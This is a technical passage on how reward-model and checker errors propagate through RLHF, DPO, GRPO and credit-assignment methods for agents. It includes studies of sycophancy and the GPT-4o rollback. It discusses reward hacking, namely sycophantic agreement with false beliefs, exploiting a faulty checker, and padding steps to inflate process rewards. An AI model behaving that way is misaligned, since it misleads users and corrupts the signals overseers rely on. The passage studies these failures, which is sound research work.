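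GRPO has no critic and also gives the first token the full advantage. Suppose a group of eight replies has four "Yes" replies that score 1.2 and four others that score 1.0. Their advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. If the "Yes" replies had received the 0.2 they deserved, the advantages would be the same size with the signs reversed, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes a gap of 0.2 count as much as a gap of 0.8. In practice, scores also vary among replies of the same kind. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average advantage of a "Yes" reply is $+0.20$ with the wrong scores and $-0.62$ with the deserved ones, so the wrong update is weaker than the right one would have been.

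*S2T-RLHF* (2026) considers a critic whose predictions are much smaller than the final score. Most tokens' advantages then have the same sign as the score, so one update makes nearly the whole response more likely or less likely. The paper assumes such a critic without measuring one. Its approximation also corresponds to $\lambda$ near 1, because at $\lambda = 0.95$ the score hardly affects the early tokens' advantages.

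Unlike the score, each token's drift penalty enters that token's advantage in full, whatever $\lambda$ is. If training has raised the probability of opening with "Yes" from 50% to 60% and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for writing it is about 0.018. At $\lambda = 0.95$, that is roughly two billion times the score's direct contribution. Unless the critic distinguishes between the openings, the penalty pulls the first token back toward the starting model.

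### Training directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the policy toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. One step of gradient descent gives

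$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Like GRPO, DPO multiplies the gradient of every token in a response by a single factor, which in DPO is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. *Se-DPO* (2026), which proposes varying the drift penalty by position, notes that standard DPO uses the same coefficient at every position. DPO has no critic and no $\lambda$. If a rater wrongly chose the "Yes" reply, the first update on that pair makes "Yes" more likely and "No" less likely, however long the replies are.

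If both responses begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel exactly. The update then starts at the first token where the responses differ, so a wrong choice between two responses that both begin with "No" doesn't directly change the probability of "No".

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ also affects how much a wrong label matters. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, falls to 0.12 when $m = 2$ and rises to 0.88 when $m = -2$. If most pairs teach the policy to correct users, a mislabelled pair that favours agreement may have a negative margin and so get more weight than the correct pairs. The weights also depend on the reference model, and *CTPD* (2026) warns that a poorly chosen one can weight the training examples badly.

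*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that margin-based losses specify only how the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses should differ. The loss can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. The lost probability then has to go to other responses, so a wrong label could encourage an opening that appears in neither response.

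Basic DPO avoids one source of error because it doesn't use a reward model to score new responses. In RLHF, the policy keeps producing responses that no rater has compared, and it can move toward the ones the reward model overrates.

### How an opening commits the response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how far the opening of a response determines the rest. They gave language models 330 harmful instructions and made each answer begin with one of five refusal phrases. The untuned Llama-2-7B answered harmfully 68.6% of the time without a set opening, but only 2.1% to 16.4% of the time with a refusal phrase. For the untuned Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models' weights stayed the same, so the opening alone produced the change.

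The chat version of Llama-2-7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of these instructions. If a reward model scores refusals too high or too low, training could therefore change a whole response by changing the probability of its first few words.

The mathematics of RLHF describes this influence precisely. Shapira and colleagues use the standard formula for the policy that best balances reward against drift. With $\beta$ as the strength of the drift penalty, it is

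$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Adding up all the responses that share a first token $y_1$ gives that token's probability:

$$\pi^*(y_1 \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid x, y_1\big].$$

The first token's probability depends on the scores of everything the starting model might write after it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score advantage of 0.2 raises the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 88%. If the responses had received the scores they deserved, that probability would have fallen to 0.03%.

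An opening can become more likely even if its average score is lower than the alternative's, because the exponential gives great weight to rare high scores. Suppose corrections always score 1.0. Agreeing replies score 0.8 nine times in ten, but the reward model mistakenly gives the tenth 1.6, perhaps because it includes an impressive list, so they average 0.88. With $\beta = 0.1$, training still makes the odds of an agreeing opening about 40 times higher, and almost all the agreeing replies are then the overrated kind. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 2$, the odds fall slightly. These results assume that training reaches its ideal end point, and an actual run may stop well short of it.

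Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives where the training signal falls along the way. Let $h_t$ be the score to expect after the first $t$ tokens. Young writes about a harm score, but the derivation works for any score of a finished response:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\big].$$

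The covariance is over the possible choices of token $t$. If every choice leads to the same expected score, that position contributes nothing. An error therefore matters at a position only if the error's expected size depends on the token chosen there, as with the two paths of the invented task.

In the Australia example, all of the error's contribution falls on the first token, even though GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Once a reply has begun with "Yes", any later token would receive the same score, so the updates to the other 499 tokens cancel on average and add only noise. An error in favour of long replies would be spread over more tokens, because many later tokens affect whether the reply continues.

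### Where training changes token probabilities

Researchers find where training has changed a model by giving the same text to the versions from before and after training and comparing their next-token probabilities at each position. A common measure of the difference is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used an early version of this method, counting a position as shifted if the trained model's most likely token was not among the base model's top three. *Nudging* (2024) used a similar test on Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b, and found more disagreement where the base model's predictions were less certain. Both papers compared base models with finished chat models, which had also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The comparisons therefore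 can't isolate the effect of preference training.

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B was much higher in the first few tokens than in later tokens. They measured it on harmful answers that another model had written. Their comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) did separate the two stages, by comparing a Llama-3-8B model after DPO with the SFT model it started from on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The KL divergence between the two models was again high in the early tokens and fell as the response continued.

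They also tested how much of each response a reward model needs. They kept only the opening portion of both responses in every preference pair, trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on the shortened data, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Preference data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
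| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Cutting responses to half their length reduced overall performance little or not at all, but results on some types of question changed a lot. When responses in the Skywork data were cut to 40% of their length, accuracy on chat questions fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. DPO followed the same overall pattern. Llama-3.1-8B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.5% to 24.9% with full responses and to 25.2% with the first half, but did not improve with the first quarter.

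According to these results, much of the information about raters' preferences is in the first half of a response, not in its first few words. In a 500-token response, the first half is 250 tokens and the first tenth is 50. When Qi, Qiu and colleagues kept only the first tenth of each UltraFeedback response, average accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 88% to 70.5%. This was still better than the 50% expected from guessing, but much of the information was lost.

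In another test, the DPO model wrote the first part of each response and the SFT model finished it. At the same total KL divergence, these responses scored higher than responses from a blend of the two models. This suggests that the early changes produce much of the gain in score. But the scores came from another reward model, so if it also overrated certain openings, its error would be counted as a benefit.

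The pattern also appears with verifiers. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics, using 32 responses to each problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. More than 83% of token positions barely changed in the version trained with DAPO, and more than 98% in the version trained with GRPO. On average, the change was largest near the start, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again at the end, although individual responses varied widely.

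Replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the trained model's gradually recovered the gain in accuracy from training, and the reverse substitution removed that gain. The replaced tokens could come from anywhere in the response, so this doesn't show that the opening produced the gain.

KL divergence isn't always concentrated at the start of a response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which uses verifiable rewards to train reasoning models to be safe, produced high KL divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and low KL divergence on general prompts.

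### Why an early change doesn't reveal a reward error

A perfectly accurate reward could produce the same pattern. Young's formula puts training pressure on every position where the choice of token affects the expected score. If the opening largely determines whether a response deserves a high score, correct scores will also change the opening most. Young also proves that, under weak training pressure, a position whose token has little effect on the score stays close to the base model. The proof assumes that each position has its own parameters, but a real language model uses the same parameters at every position.

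Other explanations don't involve the reward. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once a model has begun a refusal, the text so far largely determines the next words. Changing the parameters then has little effect on later tokens, so training mostly acts on the early ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to the way language models add up losses over a sequence, and predicts stronger gradients on early tokens under SFT, RLHF and DPO.

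The Qwen Pilot Team's results for SFT support explanations of this kind. SFT changed more positions than reinforcement learning did, but both made larger changes near the start. SFT uses no reward, so a reward error can't have caused its larger early changes.

A controlled test would train copies of one model on the same prompts and change only the reward. One copy would receive accurate scores, another scores with a known error that depends on the opening, and a third scores with random errors of the same average size. The test would then compare the copies' probabilities for the first tokens separately from those for later tokens. None of the position measurements above includes such a comparison. Egashira and colleagues' loophole for the word "Certainly" comes closest, since the false passes changed how answers began, but the error was in an automatic checker, not a learned reward model.

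Varying $\lambda$ in the same experiment would test how the error reaches the opening. With PPO and $\lambda = 0.95$, the opening should change only after the critic has learned to score the two openings differently. With $\lambda = 1$ or GRPO, the opening should start changing in the first updates.

### Length and agreement

There is better evidence that errors in ratings change whole responses. Qi, Qiu and colleagues cite earlier research in which length, formatting and emojis influenced judgements of quality. If raters prefer long answers regardless of content, for example, the reward model learns to overrate them, and training then rewards openings that lead to long answers, such as a promise to go through seven points.

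However, a change in length is weak evidence of such an error, because other parts of training can also cause it. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* notes that the drift penalty adds up over the tokens and so favours shorter responses. A badly initialized critic also led to shorter responses in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs.

Agreement with the user is more clearly linked to the ratings. Developers call a model sycophantic if it endorses the user's beliefs even when they are false. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

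To test whether reward models had learned this preference, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief to each. They generated 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the replies that endorsed the belief scored higher on average. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure.

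They then tested whether this difference predicted behaviour. For each prompt, they sampled several replies from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Taking more samples made the selected reply more likely to be sycophantic where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction. This is good evidence that the scores drive the change, since the procedure only selects replies and leaves the model unchanged.

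The same paper reports that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from, even though the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. One possible reason is that prompts don't all contribute equally. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change on a prompt is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting model's probability of agreeing. This factor is 0.25 if the model agrees half the time and 0.02 if it agrees 2% of the time. The overall result can therefore depend on a minority of prompts where the starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't. Comparing the two finished models can't confirm this explanation. The comparison also scores whole replies, so it doesn't show whether the first tokens changed more than the rest.

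Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the Australia example, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is 0.2, the gap between the two scores. With that penalty, the policy would still say "Yes" half the time, as the starting model did. Restoring the deserved scores would take a penalty of 1.0. The method needs a detector that reliably recognizes agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

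### Approval and the GPT-4o rollback

Users' approval can rise while the quality of a model's replies falls. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

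Changing the weights of the reward signals can change which reply gets the higher total reward, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main reward scores a correcting reply 0.8 higher than an agreeing one, while users' ratings score the agreeing reply 0.6 higher. If each counts for half of the total, the correcting reply leads by 0.1. If the users' ratings count for 60%, the agreeing reply leads by 0.04, and training then pushes the policy to change its opening from "No" to "Yes".

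Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own prompts, because raters tend to favour answers that match their beliefs. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, so the conjecture would apply to their ratings, but it remains untested.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

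The update reached all users on April 25. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. This reduced the problem without altering the model's weights. On April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would refine its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy.

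OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It gave no results from a model trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs ratings, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed to the problem. It also didn't report whether the update changed the openings of replies more than the rest.

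## Methods that give each step its own credit

One score for a whole episode doesn't show which step earned it, and a critic's estimates may be too inaccurate to identify that step. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to give each step its own credit. Zhang's survey counts 56 such methods for language models from January 2024 to July 2026, 31 of which deal at least partly with agents. Agents can benefit most because their runs are long, and in a longer run more correct actions share the penalty for one early mistake. On OSWorld, a set of computer desktop tasks, a run can take up to 100 turns and a million tokens.

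Giving each step its own credit can speed up learning when the final reward is correct. When the reward is wrong, the benefit depends on whether the method uses evidence other than that reward or only divides the reward differently among the steps.

### Dividing a reward divides its error

Suppose a method gives the steps of an episode credits $\tilde c_1, \ldots, \tilde c_T$ that sum to the delivered reward $\tilde R$. With the correct reward, its credits $c_1, \ldots, c_T$ would have summed to $R$. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

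$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\tilde c_t - c_t) = \tilde R - R = e.$$

The method determines which steps receive the error, but the total across all steps is always $e$, so if the first step receives none, the later steps receive all of it.

A three-turn run shows how much the division of credit matters. An agent has to find the year a bridge opened. It searches either an official archive or a discussion forum, opens a page, and answers. It succeeds 80% of the time after an archive search and 20% after a forum search, and it chooses each half the time, so its chance of success at the start is 50%. In this run it searches the forum, which lowers the chance to 20%, and opens a page with an unreliable date, which lowers it to 10%. It then gives the wrong year, but the checker marks the answer correct.

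The table measures credit against the reward expected at the start, so each row sums to the final reward minus that expectation.

| Credit | Search | Page | Answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected reward, correct mark | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Equal shares, one-off false pass | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.50 |
| Change in expected reward, one-off false pass | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.90 | +0.50 |
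| Change in expected reward, checker that passes 90% of failed forum runs | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.09 | +0.14 |

When a false pass is a one-off, crediting each step with the change in expected reward at that step assigns the whole error to the answer, and the forum search keeps its correct negative credit. Dividing the final reward equally among the steps would reward the search.

This advantage disappears if the checker regularly passes failed forum runs. The expected mark is then 0.92 after a forum search and 0.86 at the start, so the search earns positive credit. That credit is accurate for the marks the agent receives. A method that estimates it with less noise will need fewer episodes to teach the agent to prefer the forum.

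### Redistributing the final reward

RUDDER, the method for delayed rewards by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a recurrent neural network on finished episodes to predict the final reward at every step. Each step's credit is the change in that prediction. In the ideal case, the expected credit for a step is

$$Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

and the credits still to come average zero from every point in the episode. A learner can then judge an action by its immediate credit alone.

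The predictions are rarely perfect, so RUDDER adds the difference between the delivered reward and the sum of the credits as an extra reward after the last step. The error from a one-off false pass goes entirely into this correction. If the policy update uses only the credit for the current step, the correction has no direct effect on the first action. If the update uses the sum of all later rewards, that sum includes the full error at every step.

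Systematic errors reach the first action either way, because the network learns from the delivered rewards. If a forum search raises the expected mark, the network will learn to predict a higher reward after a search. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution preserves the policies that are optimal for the delivered reward, since each episode's total reward stays the same. So if the checker's errors make the forum the better choice under that reward, it remains the better choice after redistribution.

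RUDDER's experiments used correct rewards. In one, the first action selected one half of a branching tree, chance determined the rest of the route, and every point visited added to the final reward. The learner had to detect the effect of its first choice despite the later randomness, and RUDDER did so significantly faster than Monte Carlo learning or eligibility traces at every delay tested. In tests on 52 Atari games, PPO learned faster with RUDDER on 32 and reached higher final scores on 29. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistribution can create spurious rewards when the prediction changes but the true expectation doesn't.

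*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes simpler schemes. One divides the final reward equally among the steps. Another fits step rewards so that their sum is as close as possible to the final reward over many episodes. This fitting averages out random errors but reproduces systematic ones. Zhang describes a more elaborate scheme, SCAR, which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Shapley values sum to the total payoff by definition, so they also divide the whole error in the final reward among the steps.

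### Fresh continuations from the middle of a response

A half-written response is only text, so a trainer can feed it back to the model and sample new endings. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used this to replace PPO's critic. From the state $s_t$ they sample $K$ endings, score each one, and take the average:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th ending. The credit for a step is the change in this average from before the step to after it. The original response's own reward enters only the credit for the last step, so a one-off false pass on that response doesn't affect the first step's credit.

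The same reward function scores the endings, so their marks can be wrong too. With the usual nine endings, one wrong mark shifts an average by 0.11. Sampling more endings reduces the effect of random errors, but a checker that regularly passes failed forum runs will also pass failed ones among the new endings, so the extra endings provide no evidence about whether the checker is right.

Averaging only nine endings also leaves a lot of sampling noise. If the chance of success is near one half, each average has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of 0.24. If a step changes the chance of success by 0.1, its effect is therefore hard to detect in a single response, although the noise averages out over many responses.

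Kazemnejad and colleagues used the same idea to measure how good PPO's critic was. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model on the MATH competition problems and estimated the true value at each reasoning step from 256 endings. At its best, the critic came within 0.05 of this value about 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the estimates from nine endings. For most of training, the critic picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same point about as often as random guessing would.

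A standard check did not reveal this weakness, because the critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which normally indicates good training. One likely reason is that a critic can learn which problems the model tends to solve without learning which steps help solve them. With a low $\lambda$, PPO depends on the critic to tell one opening from another, so a critic that ranks steps this poorly would give early tokens very noisy credit whether or not the final reward is correct.

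The critic's values were more accurate early in a response than late, perhaps because early steps look more like the training data and the critic can rely on memorization. Most steps barely changed the chance of success, so the few that mattered were easy to miss.

VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on MATH and GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, sampling the extra endings made each iteration up to twice as slow, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time. The main experiments compared final answers with reference answers and didn't include a run with wrong rewards.

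### Looking back at a finished run

Agents can't always generate fresh endings, since that may mean repeating purchases, messages or searches. Some methods instead have a language model read the finished run and estimate what would have happened otherwise. One that Zhang describes, C3, replaces a turn with a default action and computes

$$c_t = R(\tau) - \hat R(\tau_{\setminus t}),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the actual run and $\hat R(\tau_{\setminus t})$ is the estimated reward with turn $t$ replaced.

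In the bridge example, suppose the default is an archive search and the model correctly estimates that it would have succeeded 80% of the time. The forum search should then get a credit of $0 - 0.8 = -0.8$, but the false pass changes this to $1 - 0.8 = +0.2$. The delivered reward enters the credit for all three turns, so each credit is off by 1 and the errors add up to 3. The total error can exceed the error in the reward because these credits don't have to sum to the reward.

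Hindsight Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization (HCAPO) has a language model generate alternatives for each turn after reading the whole run. Zhang points out that knowing the outcome doesn't separate luck from an action's contribution. A false pass may also lead the model to rate the forum search too favourably.

Rating steps in hindsight can still provide independent evidence if the model has information that the checker lacks or doesn't use. CriticSearch, a method for search agents, gives a frozen language model the full run and the correct answer, and has it rate each search. That model could rate the forum search as unhelpful whatever the checker decided. A wrong answer key would cause errors in both the model's ratings and the checker's decision.

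### Judging each step directly

A process reward scores an intermediate step separately from the final result. In the bridge run, a judge could mark the forum search as poor even though the final answer passed. Methods that only divide the final reward among the steps can't do this when the false passes are systematic.

Early research compared feedback on each step (process feedback) with outcome feedback on mathematics problems. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that the two led to similar rates of wrong final answers, and that outcome feedback needed fewer labels. Correct reasoning, however, required process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used harder problems and found that a reward model trained on step labels was better at picking out correct solutions than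 one trained on outcomes. It compared the reward models on choosing between finished solutions, so it didn't test how each kind of feedback changes a policy's early actions.

People labelled the steps in both studies, which is expensive. Later methods produced the labels automatically, but this often made the process reward depend on the final reward, even though it applies to a single step. Math-Shepherd, as Zhang describes it, samples several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. If the answer checker is systematically wrong, the step labels will be wrong in the same way.

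The bridge example shows how accurate a judge needs to be. With the faulty checker, forum runs average 0.92 and archive runs 0.80, a lead of 0.12 for the forum. Suppose a separate judge approves 90% of archive searches and 30% of forum searches, and each approval adds $w$ to the reward. On average, the judge adds $0.6w$ more to archive runs than to forum runs, so archive runs score higher once $w$ exceeds 0.2. A judge that approved 70% of archive searches and 80% of forum searches would increase the forum's lead at any positive $w$.

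Process rewards also give the policy a new way to raise its reward: if training maximizes the sum of step scores, it can add easy steps that score well. Ten harmless steps at 0.9 and one fatal mistake at 0.1 sum to 9.1, while a sound solution in three steps at 0.9 sums to only 2.7. Zhang describes a 2025 method, PURE, that values each step by the lowest score among that step and later ones, instead of by the sum. At the first step, the padded solution is then worth 0.1 and the sound one 0.9. This prevents padding, but one wrongly low score can now give a good solution a low value.

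Judging steps is harder for agents than for mathematics. A line of algebra is either valid or not, but the value of a search depends on what it returns. A choice that looks bad afterwards may have been the best one given what the agent knew. One method in Zhang's survey uses exact checks where possible, such as the result of running code, and a language-model judge for everything else. This combination outperformed either type of scoring alone. Another method, which had a language model judge each turn, raised the pass rate by more than 6% on a benchmark of tool-use tasks. These gains show that imperfect step scores can help, but Zhang's summaries don't mention tests of whether such scores correct a wrong final reward.

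### Two recent methods for agents

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, published in July 2026, score each tool call by how much it helps a frozen model predict the correct answer. The frozen model is a copy of the agent from before training. After each tool call, it reads the run so far and gives the average log-probability $\bar\ell_k$ of the correct answer's tokens. TRACE turns this into a remaining gap and credits the tool call for closing it:

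$$d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1, \qquad \delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

A call that halves the gap gets a credit of about 0.69, a call that changes nothing gets 0, and a call that makes the answer less predictable gets a negative credit. The sum of the $\delta_k$ depends only on the first and last gaps, so extra calls can't inflate it. A search may return only a list of links, which becomes useful when the agent opens one, so TRACE averages each call's credit with those of the next two, giving later calls less weight. It then adds 0.2 times this average to the usual GRPO advantage. Calls near the end also receive an extra share of the outcome advantage.

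TRACE uses the answer key to assign credit for a search, so the credit doesn't depend on whether the checker passed the run. But the checker uses the same key, so an error in the key would affect both the search credit and the final mark.

The independent part is also small. Suppose all eight runs in a group are wrong and the checker passes one by mistake. That run's outcome advantage is 2.65 at every turn, while an early search that halves the gap contributes at most about 0.14. An early turn would need an average credit of about −13 to cancel the false pass, so the gap would have to grow by a factor of more than 400,000 at each call included in the average. At these settings, TRACE can't reverse the effect of such an error. It helps more when the checker correctly fails all eight runs, because it can still reward a useful search when GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

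Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on artificial search questions that required several documents. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, and the average over four search benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
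| Qwen3-4B, average of four | 13.4% | 29.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4% | 36.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average of four | 16.7% | 32.5% | 38.1% |

In one series of runs with the smaller model, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 33.6% to 35.6% as the turn credit was given more weight, then fell to 31.1% at the highest weight. Each setting was run only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The main experiments didn't include a wrong final reward. The method also needs a short, known answer, which most software tasks don't have.

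*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from September 2026, combines two kinds of credit. Episode credit compares whole runs of the same task. Step credit compares the discounted returns of steps at which the agent saw the same observation. The method mixes them as

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A_t^{\text{episode}} + \lambda_t\,A_t^{\text{step}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1).$$

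Here $\lambda_t$ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE. The score $c_t$ measures how unlikely the agent's response was under its own policy, relative to its other responses in the run. Unlikely responses get more step credit, on the theory that the agent had real alternatives at those steps.

Both kinds of credit come from the delivered reward, so the method uses no outside evidence. When a failed run passes by mistake, the mixing weight barely changes the credit for its first action, because all runs of a task start from the same observation and both kinds of credit therefore come from comparing the same runs. For example, if one of eight failed runs passes by mistake and the runs are equally long, that run's first action gets an episode credit of about 2.65 and a step credit of about 2.47, and any mixture lies between the two.

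The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text, and WebShop, which simulates online shopping. Success rates reached 96.9% and 98.2% on ALFWorld, and 81.0% and 83.6% on WebShop. These were higher than the published results for GRPO and other methods, but those came from different training set-ups. The ALFWorld figures also come from one training run per model, at the checkpoint that did best in validation.

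Controlled comparisons with the smaller model are more informative. Success on ALFWorld was 85.9% with episode credit alone, 84.6% with step credit alone, and 93.1% with the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the scores among the steps of each run lowered success from 96.9% to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got more step credit. The experiments didn't include a wrong final reward.

### Measuring what a step contributed

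The most direct way to find a step's contribution is to restore the exact state before it and run the task onward from the original action, then do the same with a different action. The average difference between the outcomes is the contribution of the first action relative to the second. Zhang proves that this average is unbiased if both branches start from the same state and use the same later policy, time limit, checker and source of randomness. The estimate applies only to the chosen alternative, so a forum search may look good compared with no search but bad compared with an archive search.

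This definition depends on the checker. If the checker makes systematic errors, the experiment measures how much the action contributes to the checker's score, including those errors. Researchers could score every branch with both the training checker and a trusted grader. For the bridge task, the checker would give forum runs an average of 0.92 and archive runs 0.80, while the trusted grader would give them 0.20 and 0.80. The checker's average error would then be 0.72 after a forum search and zero after an archive search, and that difference distorts the first choice.

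These experiments take many runs when the two actions differ only slightly. The first action is easier to test, because restoring the state before it only requires restarting the task.

The granularity-adaptive paper includes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers restored 64 states from ALFWorld runs, half with higher scores $c_t$ and half with lower ones, and ran 1,024 branches from them. The agent's choices varied more across repeated attempts at the higher-scoring states, but the outcomes didn't clearly depend more on which action it chose. The estimated variation in outcomes between actions was 0.17 at higher-scoring states and 0.25 at lower-scoring ones, with a wide margin of error. At 47 of the 64 states, all eight sampled responses led to the same action, so the effects of different actions couldn't be compared there. The method's score may therefore show where the agent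 is uncertain without showing which decisions are important.

Logs are much easier to obtain than restored states, but Zhang shows that they can be insufficient to determine even the sign of a step's credit. Suppose an agent can call tool A or tool B, and an unlogged factor determines which it calls. If the agent calls each tool half the time and always succeeds, the log is consistent with two different worlds.

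| Hidden condition | Tool called | Logged result | The other tool, first world | The other tool, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Success | B would succeed | B would fail |
| 1 | B | Success | A would fail | A would succeed |

In the first world, B always succeeds and A succeeds half the time, so choosing B over A is worth $+1/2$ on average. In the second, A always succeeds and B succeeds half the time, so the same choice is worth $-1/2$. Both worlds produce identical logs, so collecting more logs wouldn't distinguish them. A perfect checker wouldn't either, because every logged reward is already correct.

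The proof depends on the agent's choice of tool following the hidden condition. If the agent chose at random given only the logged text, one tool would fail in some runs and the log would show which one. In real logs, the choice may not be random in this sense, because the logs can leave out memory, the state of a website or other things that affect both the choice and the result.

Restoring a state exactly can also be difficult. Zhang distinguishes feeding the same text back to a model, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the outside environment. The first doesn't guarantee the second, and neither reverses a change to a web page or resets a used-up request limit. Zhang cites Matteson (2026) as showing that feeding text back can add noise to estimates of token credit, which affects methods like VinePPO. The remedy is to repeat the same action from what should be the same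 state and measure how much the results vary. If two batches of identical forum searches differ by 0.05, a 0.05 difference between searching the forum and searching the archive is no evidence that the choice mattered.

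## Animal experiments that disturb the reward signal

In animals, researchers can alter the activity of the brain cells that respond to a reward without changing the reward itself. For example, a mouse that has learned that an odour precedes milk starts licking before the milk arrives. Each trial is an episode, and the early licking is an action driven by the odour. If researchers disturb the cells that respond to the milk each time it arrives, the mouse still gets its milk but learns from a wrong signal. They can then check whether its response to the odour changes on later trials.

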